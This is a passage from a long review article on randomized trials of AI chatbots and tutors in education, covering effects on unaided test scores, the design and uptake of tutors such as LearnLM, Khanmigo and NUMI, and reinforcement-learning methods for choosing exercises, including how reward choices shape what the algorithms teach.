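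ChatGPT seems to have helped partly by freeing up time. Students with access spent a smaller share of the session writing and a larger share reading and searching for information. The gains lasted for students who mainly asked for explanations and faded for those who had ChatGPT write for them. But a research assistant who read the logs counted only seven students in the second group, and a language model that classified the same conversations counted 18. Both numbers are too small to estimate how much students lose by having ChatGPT write for them.

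The two trials gave conflicting results about who benefits. In Berlin, the gains were concentrated among students who started with less knowledge and said they seldom procrastinated. In the July analysis of the Middlebury data, students with the lowest grades and admissions scores gained least. Neither trial was large enough to resolve the conflict.

### Exercises and reading

Contractor and Reyes describe 14 other randomized trials that compared students with and without AI on an unaided test. In several, students could use a general AI tool on exercises. Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2023) gave young beginners a code generator for Python tasks, and Lehmann and colleagues (2025) gave university students ChatGPT for Python practice. Bassner and colleagues (2026) used a Java exercise, and Franco and colleagues (2026) used a short Esperanto lesson followed by practice questions. In two other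 trials, students reviewed course material on construction engineering (Hou and colleagues, 2026) or orthopedics (Gan and colleagues, 2024). The table lists these trials with the four above.

| Trial | Work done with AI | Effect on the unaided test (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | Coding with a new library | −0.74 |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Math problems | −0.19 |
| Kazemitabaar and colleagues | Python exercises | −0.05 |
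| Bassner and colleagues, ChatGPT | Java exercise | −0.01 |
| Franco and colleagues, unrestricted | Esperanto lesson and practice | 0.04 |
| Lehmann and colleagues, two experiments | Python practice | 0.25 and 0.42 |
| Hou and colleagues, unguided | Reviewing course material | 0.09 |
| Contractor and Reyes | Reading and writing an essay | 0.28 |
| Fischer and colleagues, unrestricted | Reading a textbook | 0.34 |
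| Gan and colleagues | Reviewing course material | 0.40 |

The results are mostly near zero or negative for exercises and all positive for reading and review. This is probably because a chatbot can do an exercise for the student, who then misses the practice the exercise was meant to provide. When a chatbot summarizes or explains a textbook, the student still has to take in the summary or explanation to pass the test.

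Lehmann's results don't fit this pattern, though neither was significant. A fault in the first experiment restricted copying and pasting, which may have kept some students from having the chatbot do the work. Kazemitabaar and colleagues found a marginal gain of 0.41 SD on a test a week later. The type of test could also explain part of the pattern, since the Berlin and Middlebury tests were multiple-choice, while the Turkish students had to solve problems.

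The age of the models can't explain why the studies disagree. Shen and Tamkin used GPT-4o and found a loss, while Contractor and Reyes provided the same model and found a gain. The Turkish and Berlin tutors both ran on GPT-4. All of these models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones could change the size of the effects. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss from coding agents, because people can use them without stopping to think of a question.

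Incentives may matter more. In Turkey, a copied practice answer could raise a student's grade, and the programmers had instructions to hurry. The Berlin students earned money only for their test answers and for correctly estimating their scores, not for anything they did with the tutor. But paying students for test answers isn't enough to produce a gain. Franco and colleagues also paid for right answers on the exam, and students with ChatGPT attempted fewer practice questions than those who could only browse the web and did no better on the exam.

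The comparison groups differed too. The Berlin control students had 25 minutes with seven pages they couldn't annotate, so some probably had little left to do but reread. The Middlebury control students could use Google and Wikipedia, which makes the gain there more convincing. The Turkish control students had their notes and the examples a teacher had just worked through.

Both trials that found gains also held study time nearly fixed. Berlin students couldn't end the study period early, and Middlebury students who finished early had to stay until the 50-minute mark. At home, a student who finishes sooner with a chatbot can stop. Contractor and Reyes therefore caution that their result measures learning per minute of study, and that total learning could fall if students study less.

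Evidence from real courses is less encouraging. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* describes a trial in which 75 students in a proof course got an AI support system earlier than 78 classmates.

The 2026 paper reports that the early group then got higher homework scores. On the next midterm, which students took without AI, the early group averaged 70.0 and the others 71.5, not a significant difference. Strömberg and colleagues (2026), whose work Contractor and Reyes summarize, found that AI raised homework scores and lowered exam scores. The losses were concentrated among students who finished their homework unusually fast with high marks, which suggests that they had let the AI do the work.

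Access may also make people less willing to keep trying. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) cites three experiments by Liu and colleagues in which AI help improved performance on math and reading tasks. When the help ended, participants who had used it persisted less and did worse.

Advice on how to use a chatbot has had inconsistent effects. In Hou's trial, students with a structured method for writing prompts gained 0.86 SD, compared with 0.09 SD for those without one. In Franco's trial, students with brief written guidance on using ChatGPT to learn scored 0.12 SD below the control group, but the difference was not significant.

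### Why pooled estimates disagree

Some reviews report much larger benefits than most of these trials found. *Does Generative Artificial Intelligence Improve Students' Higher-Order Thinking?*, a meta-analysis of 29 experiments and quasi-experiments, found an average effect of 0.61 SD. Wang and Fan's 2025 meta-analysis of ChatGPT studies also reported a large average benefit. Critics of such estimates object to averaging results from work done with AI and work done without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) makes a related distinction between using an existing ability and forming a new one.

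The Turkish trial shows how much the mixing can matter. Dividing each effect by the control group's SD gives these figures:

| | Practice (SD) | Exam (SD) | Average of the two (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 0.48 | −0.19 | 0.14 |
| GPT Tutor | 1.26 | −0.01 | 0.62 |

Averaging the two columns would show a small benefit for GPT Base and a large one for GPT Tutor, even though GPT Base lowered exam scores and GPT Tutor's students did no better on the exam than the control group.

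Contractor and Reyes avoided this problem by including only trials with unaided tests and control groups without AI. In their July version, the average effect across 13 trials was 0.18 SD. This is a better estimate of learning, but it still combines results from plain chatbots, guarded tutors and teacher-led lessons. A school deciding whether to allow ChatGPT for algebra homework should give more weight to the trials with exercises, where open access usually brought no clear gain and sometimes a loss.

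## Do language models designed as tutors produce more learning?

The guarded tutor in the Turkish trial avoided the harm of open access to GPT-4 but didn't raise exam scores. Researchers have also compared tutors built on language models with good classes, human tutors, ordinary practice software and courses without AI. The clearest gains came in short sessions that researchers or teachers arranged. When schools and universities provided a tutor for a semester or longer and left it to students to ask for help, most seldom did. The results of those trials ranged from small gains to lower grades.

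### Short, supervised sessions

The largest effect comes from a Harvard physics course. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) split 194 students into two groups. In the first week, one group attended an active-learning class while the other studied the same topic at home with PS2 Pal, an AI tutor built for the course. The next week, the groups swapped. The topics were surface tension and fluid flow, and students took a test right after each session. Students scored an estimated 0.73 to 1.3 SD higher with the tutor than with the class, and spent 49 minutes on it compared with 60 in class.

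An active class is a demanding comparison, since students had learned more in such classes than in polished lectures in Deslauriers's experiment at the same university. But no group studied at home with well-made materials and no language model, so some of the gain may have come from working alone at one's own pace. The researchers also tested students immediately, so the trial doesn't show what they remembered later. According to the broadcaster KQED, the researchers scheduled the home sessions and supervised them over Zoom, so the trial doesn't show how often students would open the tutor unprompted. Kestin told KQED that AI was not yet good at tasks that require knowing a lot about a person, including what a student has already learned in class.

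Google's LearnLM team and Eedi (2025), in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, compared an AI tutor with human tutors. The trial ran for seven weeks in five UK secondary schools, with 165 students aged 13 to 15 who used Eedi's math platform in class. When they got the first question of a short unit wrong, 91 of the students saw a pre-written hint about their error, and the other 74 got a text chat. The platform randomly assigned each chat to either a human tutor or LearnLM, and a human tutor checked every LearnLM message before it was sent.

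| | Right on retrying the same question | Right on any later attempt in the unit | Right on the first question of the next unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LearnLM, supervised | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Guessing | 33.3% | 66.7% | 25% |

The first column is weak evidence of learning because students had just discussed that exact question. The last column is better evidence because it covers a new topic, on which they hadn't yet had help. There, students tutored by LearnLM did 10 points better than students given hints, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. LearnLM's lead over human tutors was 5.5 points, with a 95% credible interval from 1.4 points behind to 12.4 points ahead. This is stronger evidence that supervised LearnLM was about as good as a human tutor than that it was better. The new topic came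 right after the tutored one, so nobody knows whether the advantage lasted.

Supervisors approved 76.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 draft messages with no more than two characters changed, and a later review of their edits found only five factual errors. The most common reason for an edit was pacing (44.3%), because LearnLM kept asking probing questions after students had lost patience or already understood. An unsupervised version would have sent those messages, and the trial can't show how students would have responded. LearnLM's task was also easier than diagnosing errors from scratch, because its prompt included Eedi's explanation of the misconception behind each wrong option.

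In another trial, the AI advised human tutors. *Research Notes*, from Stanford University's SCALE education research initiative, describes a test of Tutor CoPilot with 1,000 elementary school students. The program suggested three replies, which the tutor could choose from, edit or regenerate. Students whose tutors had the program were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and up to 9 points more likely if their tutor was inexperienced or had low ratings. Tutors with the program more often asked students to explain their thinking, which may be why it helped.

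### When students have to ask

In all of these trials, someone other than the student started the session. In the Khanmigo trial in Tennessee, which found a gain of 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year, students had to start the conversation themselves. *One Click Away* reports that the researchers, Philip Oreopoulos and Nina Low, randomly chose one or two grades in each of 18 middle schools. For two school years, students in those grades who needed extra help with math used Khan Academy, with Khanmigo available, in daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. The other grades kept their usual sessions, which in 14 of the 18 schools already included practice software without a conversational tutor.

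The chosen grades did about 30 more minutes of Khan Academy practice a week, so the gain could have come from the practice alone. Earlier estimates for Khan Academy without Khanmigo imply a similar gain per hour of practice. Those estimates don't come from a randomized trial, but they suggest that the extra practice, rather than the AI, produced most of the gain.

Judging by the message logs, this may be because most students made little use of Khanmigo. Although 96% of students tried it at least once, the median student sent it messages on a third of the days they practiced, and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The news site Chalkbeat reports that many others were off topic or were attempts to get Khanmigo to reveal the answer.

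With so little use, even a good tutor would have a small average effect. Suppose talking through the mistakes from every session would add 0.2 SD over a year, and the benefit is proportional to use. Students who did this 17% of the time would gain 0.034 SD, which a school trial could easily miss. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well Khanmigo teaches.

*What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, by Khan Academy's founder, focuses on a larger figure, the implied gain of 0.14 SD for active students. That figure includes the effect of the extra practice, so it isn't an estimate of what the AI adds.

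In January 2026, Khan Academy made the tutor more visible by opening the chat window by default, but the logs show no detectable change in how often students wrote to it. A later redesign activates Khanmigo throughout practice, but it came too late for the trial.

Children in a Stanford study of an AI literacy tutor used it even less. They averaged about two minutes a week in one school district and five in another, according to LA School Report, instead of the planned two 30-minute sessions. The researchers couldn't tell whether the tutor worked, according to Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026). Assigning people to encourage the children increased use but didn't raise achievement.

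### What AI adds to practice software

To isolate the effect of the AI, a trial needs a control group that uses the same software without the AI. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) ran such a trial with NUMI, a math practice program they built for it. More than 6,000 students in grades 6 to 8, in the same district as the Khanmigo trial, used NUMI for one class period and took a short test about a week later. All had videos, practice problems and immediate feedback.

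The researchers varied two things independently:

- **Help:** After a mistake, half of the students saw a worked solution. The others could go through the problem step by step with an AI tutor that avoided giving direct answers. They could also sometimes ask for a hint about the first step.
- **Progression:** Half of the students had to get three questions in a row right before moving on. The others could move on much sooner.

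Each student practiced one of two topics, and the test covered both, so scores on the unpracticed topic served as a baseline.

Among students without AI, the three-in-a-row rule led to 4.6 more completed questions in the first exercise but only 1.2 more right answers, so about three quarters of the additional attempts were wrong. The rule also raised the share of students who reached a streak of three, which was supposed to measure learning, by 29 percentage points. A week later, however, students who had practiced under the rule scored no better than those who hadn't. Some may have kept trying until they got a lucky streak, or succeeded only because the problems were so similar.

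The AI tutor slowed students down. They completed about one fewer question in the first exercise without the streak rule and about three fewer with it. But after a mistake, they were more likely to get their next attempt right and needed fewer attempts to recover.

On the delayed test, the AI made no detectable difference to students without the streak rule. Among students with the rule, it raised the share who correctly answered the question on their first exercise by about 3 percentage points and had essentially no effect on the matching question from the unpracticed topic. Three points is small, but one class period can't be expected to do much more, since practicing without AI or the rule had raised scores on that question by only about 4 points.

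The result was only marginally significant, and it's the most favorable of several comparisons. Oreopoulos and colleagues focus on the first exercise because nearly every student reached it, while the slower pace with AI kept some from reaching the second. That is a sound reason, but the estimate for both exercises together was too imprecise to confirm a gain. They explain the pattern by arguing that students have little reason to study a mistake if they can simply move on, but have one if they need three right answers in a row.

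### Explaining the mistake or guiding its correction

NUMI's tutor explained errors and also asked questions about them, so the experiment couldn't separate their effects. Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, tested the two separately. They recruited 400 US adults online who had failed a question about writing an equation for the dimensions of a fenced area. Each then did three practice problems of this type. In one, a yard needs 500 feet of fencing and has a 10-foot gate that needs none, so the answer is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500.

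After each attempt, participants received one of four kinds of feedback:

- the correct equation only;
- the correct equation and a general explanation written in advance;
- the same equation and explanation, plus two or three sentences from a language model about the participant's own error;
- a chat in which a language model asked guiding questions until the participant found the equation, or gave the answer after six replies.

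Participants corrected 64% of their errors in the chats. On harder versions of the practice problems, tested right afterward, the chat group scored 9 percentage points (0.24 SD) higher than the two explanation groups. The personalized explanations had no detectable advantage over the general one, and neither was reliably better than seeing the correct equation alone.

This is close to the experiment needed to decide whether a tutor should explain a student's particular error or simply reteach the method. Both explanations came at the same moment, and the sessions took about the same time, 7.3 minutes with personalized explanations and 6.8 without. Sleeman and colleagues also found no difference with human tutors in 1989. However, with about 100 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of 0.2 SD. The personalized sentences were also added to the general explanation,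 so they may have been redundant. A short message that replaced the explanation might do better.

The benefit of guided correction is uncertain too. It was barely significant (p = 0.048) and did not extend to the two test questions that went beyond the practiced skills. Participants in the chats also spent 13.3 minutes on the session, about 6 minutes longer than the explanation groups, who could have done two or three more problems in that time. If we subtract 5 test points per hour, as in the earlier comparison of tutors A and B, the extra 6 minutes take away half a point, much less than the chats' measured benefit. But in a class of fixed length, the chats should be compared with those extra problems, and no group in the experiment did them.

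The gain is more credible partly because Asher and colleagues had publicly predicted there would be none. They had also expected participants to find the chats more burdensome, but chat participants reported less frustration and rated their own learning 0.52 SD higher than the explanation groups did. So hard work doesn't always feel unproductive, although it did to the students in Deslauriers's active classes.

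### A course assistant and lower grades

A large trial at the University of Maryland seemed to show that an AI tutor did harm. Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 students and 30 instructors in fall 2025 in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. They grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses and randomly chose half of them to add the tutor to their course websites. The tutor ran on GPT-4o and drew on materials the instructor selected.

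| Outcome | Effect of access (SD) |
|---|---|
| Final grade, sections of the same course | −0.37 |
| Final grade, all courses | −0.29 |
| Days active on the course website, same course | −0.51 |
| Participation in online course activities, same course | −0.90 |

The grade effect across all courses was marginally significant. The abstract of an earlier version, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (2026), gave only the larger figure. Estimated losses were more than twice as large for first-generation students as for others. Liu and colleagues suggest that an AI tutor may draw students away from existing learning activities. In about 74% of requests to the assistant, students sought information, explanations or solutions, and in fewer than 1% they asked for feedback on their own work.

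However, Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40% of those had a single session. Effects this large are implausible with so little use. If the assistant affected only the students who used it, an average loss of 0.37 SD in grades would mean that their grades fell by about 0.37 / 0.15 = 2.5 SD. The same calculation gives a fall of 6 SD in their participation. The University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* also reports that the findings held for students who had access but never used the tool.

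If the losses are real, then, something other than use of the assistant must have caused most of them. Students might have taken an official AI tool on the course page as a sign that AI was acceptable, and turned to ChatGPT or another private tool. Instructors might also have changed how they ran their courses. The trial can't confirm either explanation.

A simpler possibility is that the two groups of instructors differed by chance. With only 15 instructors in each group, a few strict graders could shift the average, and having thousands of students doesn't reduce that risk much. Grades are a weak outcome because the same work can earn a B from one instructor and an A from another. Participation has a similar problem. It counts quizzes, discussion posts and submitted assignments, so it will be lower for an instructor who sets fewer of them. A common exam, graded by people who didn't know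 which sections had the assistant, would have been much better evidence.

The trial also provides little evidence about tutoring, because the assistant gave direct answers by default. It had a tutor mode that guided students toward answers, but only two instructors had that mode on at the end of the term. *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the provost, Jennifer King Rice, who commissioned and co-authored the study, said it had produced no clear findings. The university has sensibly put off making the assistant more widely available, but the results don't establish that the assistant lowered anyone's grade.

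*Guidance Over Adoption* (2026), a study in Chile, is easier to interpret. Encouraging econometrics students to use an assistant built for their course increased reported use but did not improve their midterm scores.

*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a more favorable study that Jing Liu, who led the Maryland trial, released the same month. In this study, 6,000 middle schoolers in Arizona used Goblins, a math website whose AI tutor could help by text, voice or drawings on a shared whiteboard. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less. Nobody assigned students to use it more, so the frequent users may have scored higher because they were more motivated.

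Half of the students reached two problems a week on Goblins, whereas about 5% use a typical program as recommended. Teachers chose and assigned the problems, which may explain the difference. But two problems a week is not much, and only 6% of students used Goblins for half an hour a week.

### Features of the tutors that helped

Stanford SCALE's November 2026 review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, counts 52 studies that estimate the causal effects of AI in education, up from 20 in March. Five of the new studies examined AI for students in US schools; the March review had found no such studies. According to the review, the findings don't yet generalize to US schools as a whole. Stanford SCALE's brief *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* concludes that many students don't engage with AI tutors and that adding human oversight improves engagement but not achievement.

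People's different jobs in the studies may explain why that conclusion seems to conflict with the results for LearnLM and Tutor CoPilot. In the literacy study, they encouraged children to use the program, while with LearnLM and Tutor CoPilot, they were tutors who decided what to say to the student.

The trials also differ in what starts the help:

| Tutor | What starts the help | Result without the tutor |
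|---|---|---|
| PS2 Pal | a scheduled session | large gain, tested immediately |
| LearnLM, supervised | a wrong answer | ahead of hints on the next topic |
| Guided correction, Asher and colleagues | submitting an answer | gain on practiced skills, tested immediately |
| NUMI with the streak rule | usually a wrong answer | possible small gain after a week |
| Khanmigo | usually the student | small gain over the year, probably from practice |
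| Maryland assistant | the student | lower grades, cause unclear |

In the first four rows, students got help without having to seek it. In the three that begin with an answer, they also had to try the problem first, and the tutor then responded to their attempt. This fits the older research on help avoidance.

Prepared content is another common feature. LearnLM had an explanation of each misconception, and Asher's tutor had the correct equation and a written explanation. Prepared content isn't enough by itself, though. The guarded tutor in Turkey, which responded only when students wrote to it, had teachers' notes on every problem and still produced no measurable gain.

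The pattern could have another cause, since the trials with automatic help were also shorter and mostly tested students sooner. A better test would randomly assign students to one of two versions of the same tutor for a full year, then give everyone the same unaided exam. One version would start a conversation after each mistake, and the other would wait for the student to start one.

These trials also had a fixed sequence, a teacher or the student's test scores determine the next problem. In Taipei, a tutor that used students' work to choose each problem raised scores on a handwritten final exam by 0.15 standard deviations, according to AEI's *AI works in education when it makes learning harder not easier*.

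## What happened when algorithms were rewarded for choosing good exercises?

The Taipei tutor used reinforcement learning to choose exercises, in which an algorithm looks for the choices that maximize a numerical reward. Researchers have used this idea to order exercises since the 1960s, at first under other names. Results have depended heavily on what the algorithm was rewarded for and how well its model of learning fit real students.

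### Teaching as a decision process

Groen and Atkinson (1966), in *Models for Optimizing the Learning Process*, restated teaching as a series of decisions with a mathematical model of learning inside it. The modern form is called a partially observable Markov decision process:

| Part | In a tutor |
|---|---|
| State | What the student knows, which the tutor can't observe |
| Action | The next exercise |
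| Transition | The probability that an exercise changes the state |
| Observation | The student's answer, a noisy sign of the state |
| Reward | A number for each outcome the designer values |
| Horizon | How many exercises there is time for |

A policy is a rule that uses the student's record so far to choose the next exercise, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward. The mathematics of finding the best policy grew partly out of work on teaching. Edward Sondik took up the problem in his 1971 dissertation, an early general treatment, because of Richard Smallwood's results on teaching strategies.

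Bayesian knowledge tracing supplies the states, transitions and observations, but it has no explicit reward. A designer could give one point whenever the estimated probability that a student knows a skill passes the mastery threshold of 0.95, or one point for each skill the student has actually learned. These two rewards can lead to very different teaching, according to a 2019 review of this research.

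Suppose there is time for one more problem. The student's estimate is 0.92 for adding fractions and 0.30 for dividing them. With the knowledge-tracing parameters used earlier, the two choices compare like this:

| Next problem | Chance that the estimate passes 0.95 | Expected increase in skills learned |
|---|---|---|
| Adding fractions | 84% | 0.008 |
| Dividing fractions | 0% | 0.070 |

A tutor rewarded for its estimate of the student's knowledge sets another addition problem, which will probably confirm what the student already knows. The expected learning gain from a division problem is almost nine times as large, so a tutor rewarded for learning sets that instead. The designer still has to calculate the gain from the model.

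### Atkinson's vocabulary experiment again

Atkinson's program for teaching German words used the second kind of reward, because it counted only words the student had learned permanently. *Optimizing the Learning of a Second-Language Vocabulary* (Atkinson, 1972) also compares a fourth group with the other three. Each of the four groups had 30 Stanford students.

| Who or what chose the words | Correct a week later |
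|---|---|
| Model with separate values for each word | 79% |
| The student | 58% |
| Model that treated all words as equally hard | 54% |
| Random order | 38% |

The two models differed only in their parameters, which Atkinson had estimated from a pilot study. One used the same five parameters for the whole vocabulary, and the other used five for each of the 84 words, or 420 in all. Students taught with the word-specific parameters scored 25 percentage points higher than those taught with the shared ones, who did no better than students who chose for themselves.

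Both versions looked only one trial ahead because planning further took too long even on a large computer. Simulations suggested that this shortcut came close to the best possible policy for several models of this type.

### Where learned policies beat the alternatives

The 2019 review collected experiments that compared a policy derived from student data with another way of ordering instruction. In 21 of them, at least one such policy did significantly better than every alternative. The review gives the total as 36 in one place and 41 in another, so the share is either 58% or 51%. Four others found a benefit only for weaker students, four had mixed results, ten found no significant difference, and in one the alternative did better.

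Success varied widely between the review's five groups of studies:

| What the algorithm chose | Example | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Independent facts | Foreign vocabulary | Better than the alternatives in 11 of 14 studies |
| Examples of a concept | Numbers that do or don't fit a hidden rule | Mostly better than at least some alternatives |
| Type of activity | Worked example or problem | Better in 4 of 10 studies, and for weaker students only in another 4 |
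| Topics that build on each other | Fractions | No clear success; results were mixed or null |
| Exercises for a goal other than learning | Levels completed in a game | Both studies achieved their goal |

The review's main explanation is that algorithms did best when psychological theory limited what they had to work out from data. For vocabulary, decades of memory research describe how people forget and why they should space out their practice. For activity types, algorithms can draw on research about worked examples for novices, and they have only two or three options to choose from. There is no comparable theory of when a student should move from number lines to equivalent fractions. The student's state may then depend on everything they have done so far, and modeling that could take an enormous amount of data.

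The vocabulary studies offer some direct support. Two of the three that found no benefit used a model without forgetting, in which returning to a word later has no advantage. In a 1969 experiment, a policy based on that model did not significantly beat random order, while one based on a richer model did. In the one study where the alternative won, it used a newer and better psychological model, which beat Atkinson's model even though only Atkinson's had been fitted to data.

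The explanation is harder to test by comparing groups of studies, though, because the successful ones had other advantages. Their students were usually learning something entirely new, often in a single laboratory session. Of the 15 studies in classrooms, only three found a significant overall advantage for the learned policy. Studies that found a benefit were also more likely to compare the algorithm only with random order or other unproven policies (71%, against 35% of studies that found none). Beating random order shows that order matters, but a teacher's ordinary sequence might also beat random order.

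### A policy that is optimal in the wrong model

Researchers usually train an algorithm on a simulated student before using it with real ones. The algorithm finds the policy that works best in the simulation, even where the simulation is wrong. If the simulated student never forgets, the algorithm will assign no value to revisiting old material. Testing the policy on the same simulated student will not reveal the problem, because the test contains the same mistake. The review describes several experiments in which a single student model predicted a benefit that real students did not show.

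One safeguard is to fit several plausible student models to the same records and try every policy in each. The review calls this a robust evaluation matrix. An invented example gives predicted test scores:

| Policy | Model without forgetting | Model with forgetting | Model with prerequisites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy for the first model | 82 | 58 | 61 |
| Ordinary fixed order | 70 | 64 | 66 |
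| Cautious adaptive policy | 76 | 68 | 69 |

A designer with only the first model would choose the policy in the top row, which does worse than the ordinary order if either of the other two models is right. The cautious policy beats the ordinary order under all three models.

Another method, importance sampling, needs no student model. Among the records of students who received varied sequences, it gives more weight to those whose sequences the new policy would likely have chosen. Researchers used it in a fractions game to pick a policy that then increased the number of levels players completed.

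These checks can still fail. Researchers used several models to choose a policy for a fractions tutor, and all the models predicted a gain. In the experiment, the policy did no better than the standard sequence. The students differed from those in the earlier data, and the problems came in a different order. The models probably all failed to account for these differences.

Bassen, Balaji and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities*, had no earlier records at all. They tried their algorithm on two kinds of simulated student, then let it keep learning from real ones in a 90-minute linear algebra course for Amazon employees. Apart from a constant, the reward was:

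**Reward** = test questions that went from wrong to right − 0.2 × activities assigned

This is close to the learning objective defined at the start, except that it counts activities instead of hours. An activity was worth assigning only if it raised the learner's test score by at least a fifth of a question. Over time, the algorithm cut the average number of activities from about ten to about four, without lowering the average gain. People who followed it gained more than those who did all 12 activities in a fixed order. They gained about as much as people who chose their own path, and fewer of them dropped out.

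Of the 1,987 people who enrolled, only 91 were in the fixed-order group and 66 in the self-directed group, so comparisons with those groups are imprecise. The final test came at the end of the course and repeated the questions from the first test. Training a policy on those results does not reward it for assigning practice whose benefits appear only a month later.

### A reward for quiz answers

Hallmark (2026), in *PedagoReLearn*, deliberately left forgetting out of a simulation to see what an algorithm would do. At each step, the algorithm could teach, quiz or review, and the simulated student moved up through levels of mastery without ever slipping back. The rewards were:

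- −1 for every step;
- +1 for a correct quiz answer and −0.20 for a wrong one;
- +500 when the student had mastered everything.

A correct quiz answer therefore cancels the penalty for its step, while teaching and review always lose a point. The algorithm learned to choose quizzes most often and reached mastery in 25 to 26 steps, compared with 37 for a fixed rotation of the three actions. Hallmark attributes the preference for quizzes to the immediate reward and warns that such a policy may neglect lasting learning.

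Quizzes made up 36% to 39% of the learned policy's actions, only slightly more than the 33% in the fixed rotation. Because the learned policy also finished sooner, it gave each student about nine or ten quizzes, compared with about 12 in the rotation. Quizzing can also be good for memory. The more serious flaw is that the simulated student never loses "mastery" once it is reached, so the algorithm could earn all 500 points with lessons that real students would forget by the following week.

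### The Taipei trial

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of ordering practice problems in a five-month Python course in Taipei high schools. The researchers randomly assigned each student to either a fixed sequence from easy to hard or a sequence in which an algorithm chose among four levels of difficulty after each problem. Both groups had the same video lectures and the same GPT-4o chatbot, which was told not to give direct answers.

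Chung and colleagues defined the learner state as the number of serious attempts a student would need on a standard problem. Basic Bayesian knowledge tracing would have worked badly here, because students resubmitted their code until it passed and rarely got it right the first time. To count serious attempts, a language model read each student's successive versions of the code and included only those that changed the logic, ignoring fixes to spacing or typos. In data from the platform, this count explained 14% of the variation in learning outcomes, compared with 8% for the raw number of submissions. The quality of a student's earlier conversations with the chatbot helped the program predict whether they would learn quickly or slowly.

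After each problem, the expected number of attempts falls toward a personal minimum *m*:

**New attempts** = *m* + (old attempts − *m*) · exp(−*s*(1.2 + *d*))

Here *s* is the student's learning speed and *d* is the difficulty, from 0 to 3. For a student who needs 5 attempts, with *m* = 1 and *s* = 0.2, an easy problem lowers that number to 4.1 and a very hard one to 2.7. In this model, harder problems always teach more, even to a beginner.

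The algorithm earned 1 point when a problem's difficulty matched the level the researchers considered right for the student's estimated skill, and lost a quarter of a point for each level it was off. The reward did not include exam scores. The researchers set the target levels by hand, using a pilot study and the theory that students learn best from work slightly beyond what they can already do. In simulations, a different algorithm trained on the same reward always chose the hardest problems until the researchers increased the penalty for starting too hard. The simulated students followed the same equations the planner used, so only the trial could test whether those equations were useful.

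At the end of the course, students took a written exam in person without any devices. Those with adaptive sequences scored 0.15 SD higher (95% confidence interval roughly 0.02 to 0.28), or about 3.5 points above the control group's average of about 32. Chung and colleagues compare the gain to six to nine months of schooling, but that conversion uses typical yearly progress in school systems. The exam was written for this one course, so the comparison probably overstates the tutor's benefit, as course-specific tests usually do.

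The result is still notable because the fixed sequence was a fair comparison. The researchers also list three earlier mathematics studies that compared an algorithm with problems in ascending difficulty, and none found a significant difference in test scores. Those studies each had between 73 and 212 students, too few to reliably detect a gain of 0.15 SD.

### Who was left out

The trial enrolled 1,047 students, and the main analysis includes 770:

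| Reason for exclusion | Students |
|---|---|
| Did not take the exam | 94 |
| Flagged for cheating on the exam | 29 |
| Seniors on an accelerated schedule | 154 |

The exclusion rates were almost the same in both groups, 26.7% and 26.2%. The researchers had announced the first two exclusions in advance, but not the third, which removed the seniors. They explain that technical delays kept the algorithm from running for the first month of the seniors' course, about half its length, which is a good reason to expect a smaller effect. With the seniors included, the estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.12 SD and is no longer significant at the usual 5% level. This lower estimate better reflects what the program delivered, while the higher one is a better guide to what the algorithm does when it works.

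Beginners gained 0.22 SD, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. The difference between these groups was not quite significant (p = 0.066).

### Better problems or more work?

Students with adaptive sequences completed about as many problems as the others but spent more time and made more attempts. Chung and colleagues used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the gain came through each of these differences. Either the extra time or the extra attempts alone could statistically account for nearly all of it. The researchers conclude that the algorithm worked by keeping students engaged.

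The trial randomly assigned problem sequences, but not effort, so this conclusion is less certain than the exam result. Students who persist may also be more motivated or have more help at home, and a moderate influence from unmeasured factors like these would eliminate the estimated effect through effort. The researchers acknowledge that the relationship may not be causal. Extra time also doesn't necessarily indicate engagement, since harder problems take longer and the adaptive group got harder problems on average.

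To check whether difficulty alone explained the gain, the researchers analyzed the pilot study, which had assigned difficulty at random. They found no significant benefit from harder problems, but the analysis included only 28 students. The estimated gain was 0.42 SD per level of difficulty, with a margin of error that included both no effect and a very large one. A fixed sequence of harder problems might therefore have worked as well.

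The trial also did not test whether reading students' code and chats helped, because no group had an adaptive sequence without those signals. In the researchers' simulations, removing the language-model features used to predict learning speed lowered the average reward only from 0.942 to 0.935. Separating these explanations would require two more groups, one with a harder fixed sequence and one with an adaptive sequence based only on ordinary submission records. If the harder fixed sequence took students just as long and raised their scores just as much, schools could get the same gain without the algorithm.

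## Can a language model be trained on a reward for teaching?

The algorithm in Taipei chose only the difficulty of the next problem. Researchers have also used rewards to train the tutor's replies. This is harder because training requires scores for thousands of conversations, and a delayed test taken without help would take too long to provide them. Researchers instead use quick estimates from other language models, which predict the student's next answer, simulate the student or grade the teaching. Training on these estimates clearly changes how a tutor behaves, but none of the teams below measured whether real students learned more.

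### Ranking replies by the student's next answer

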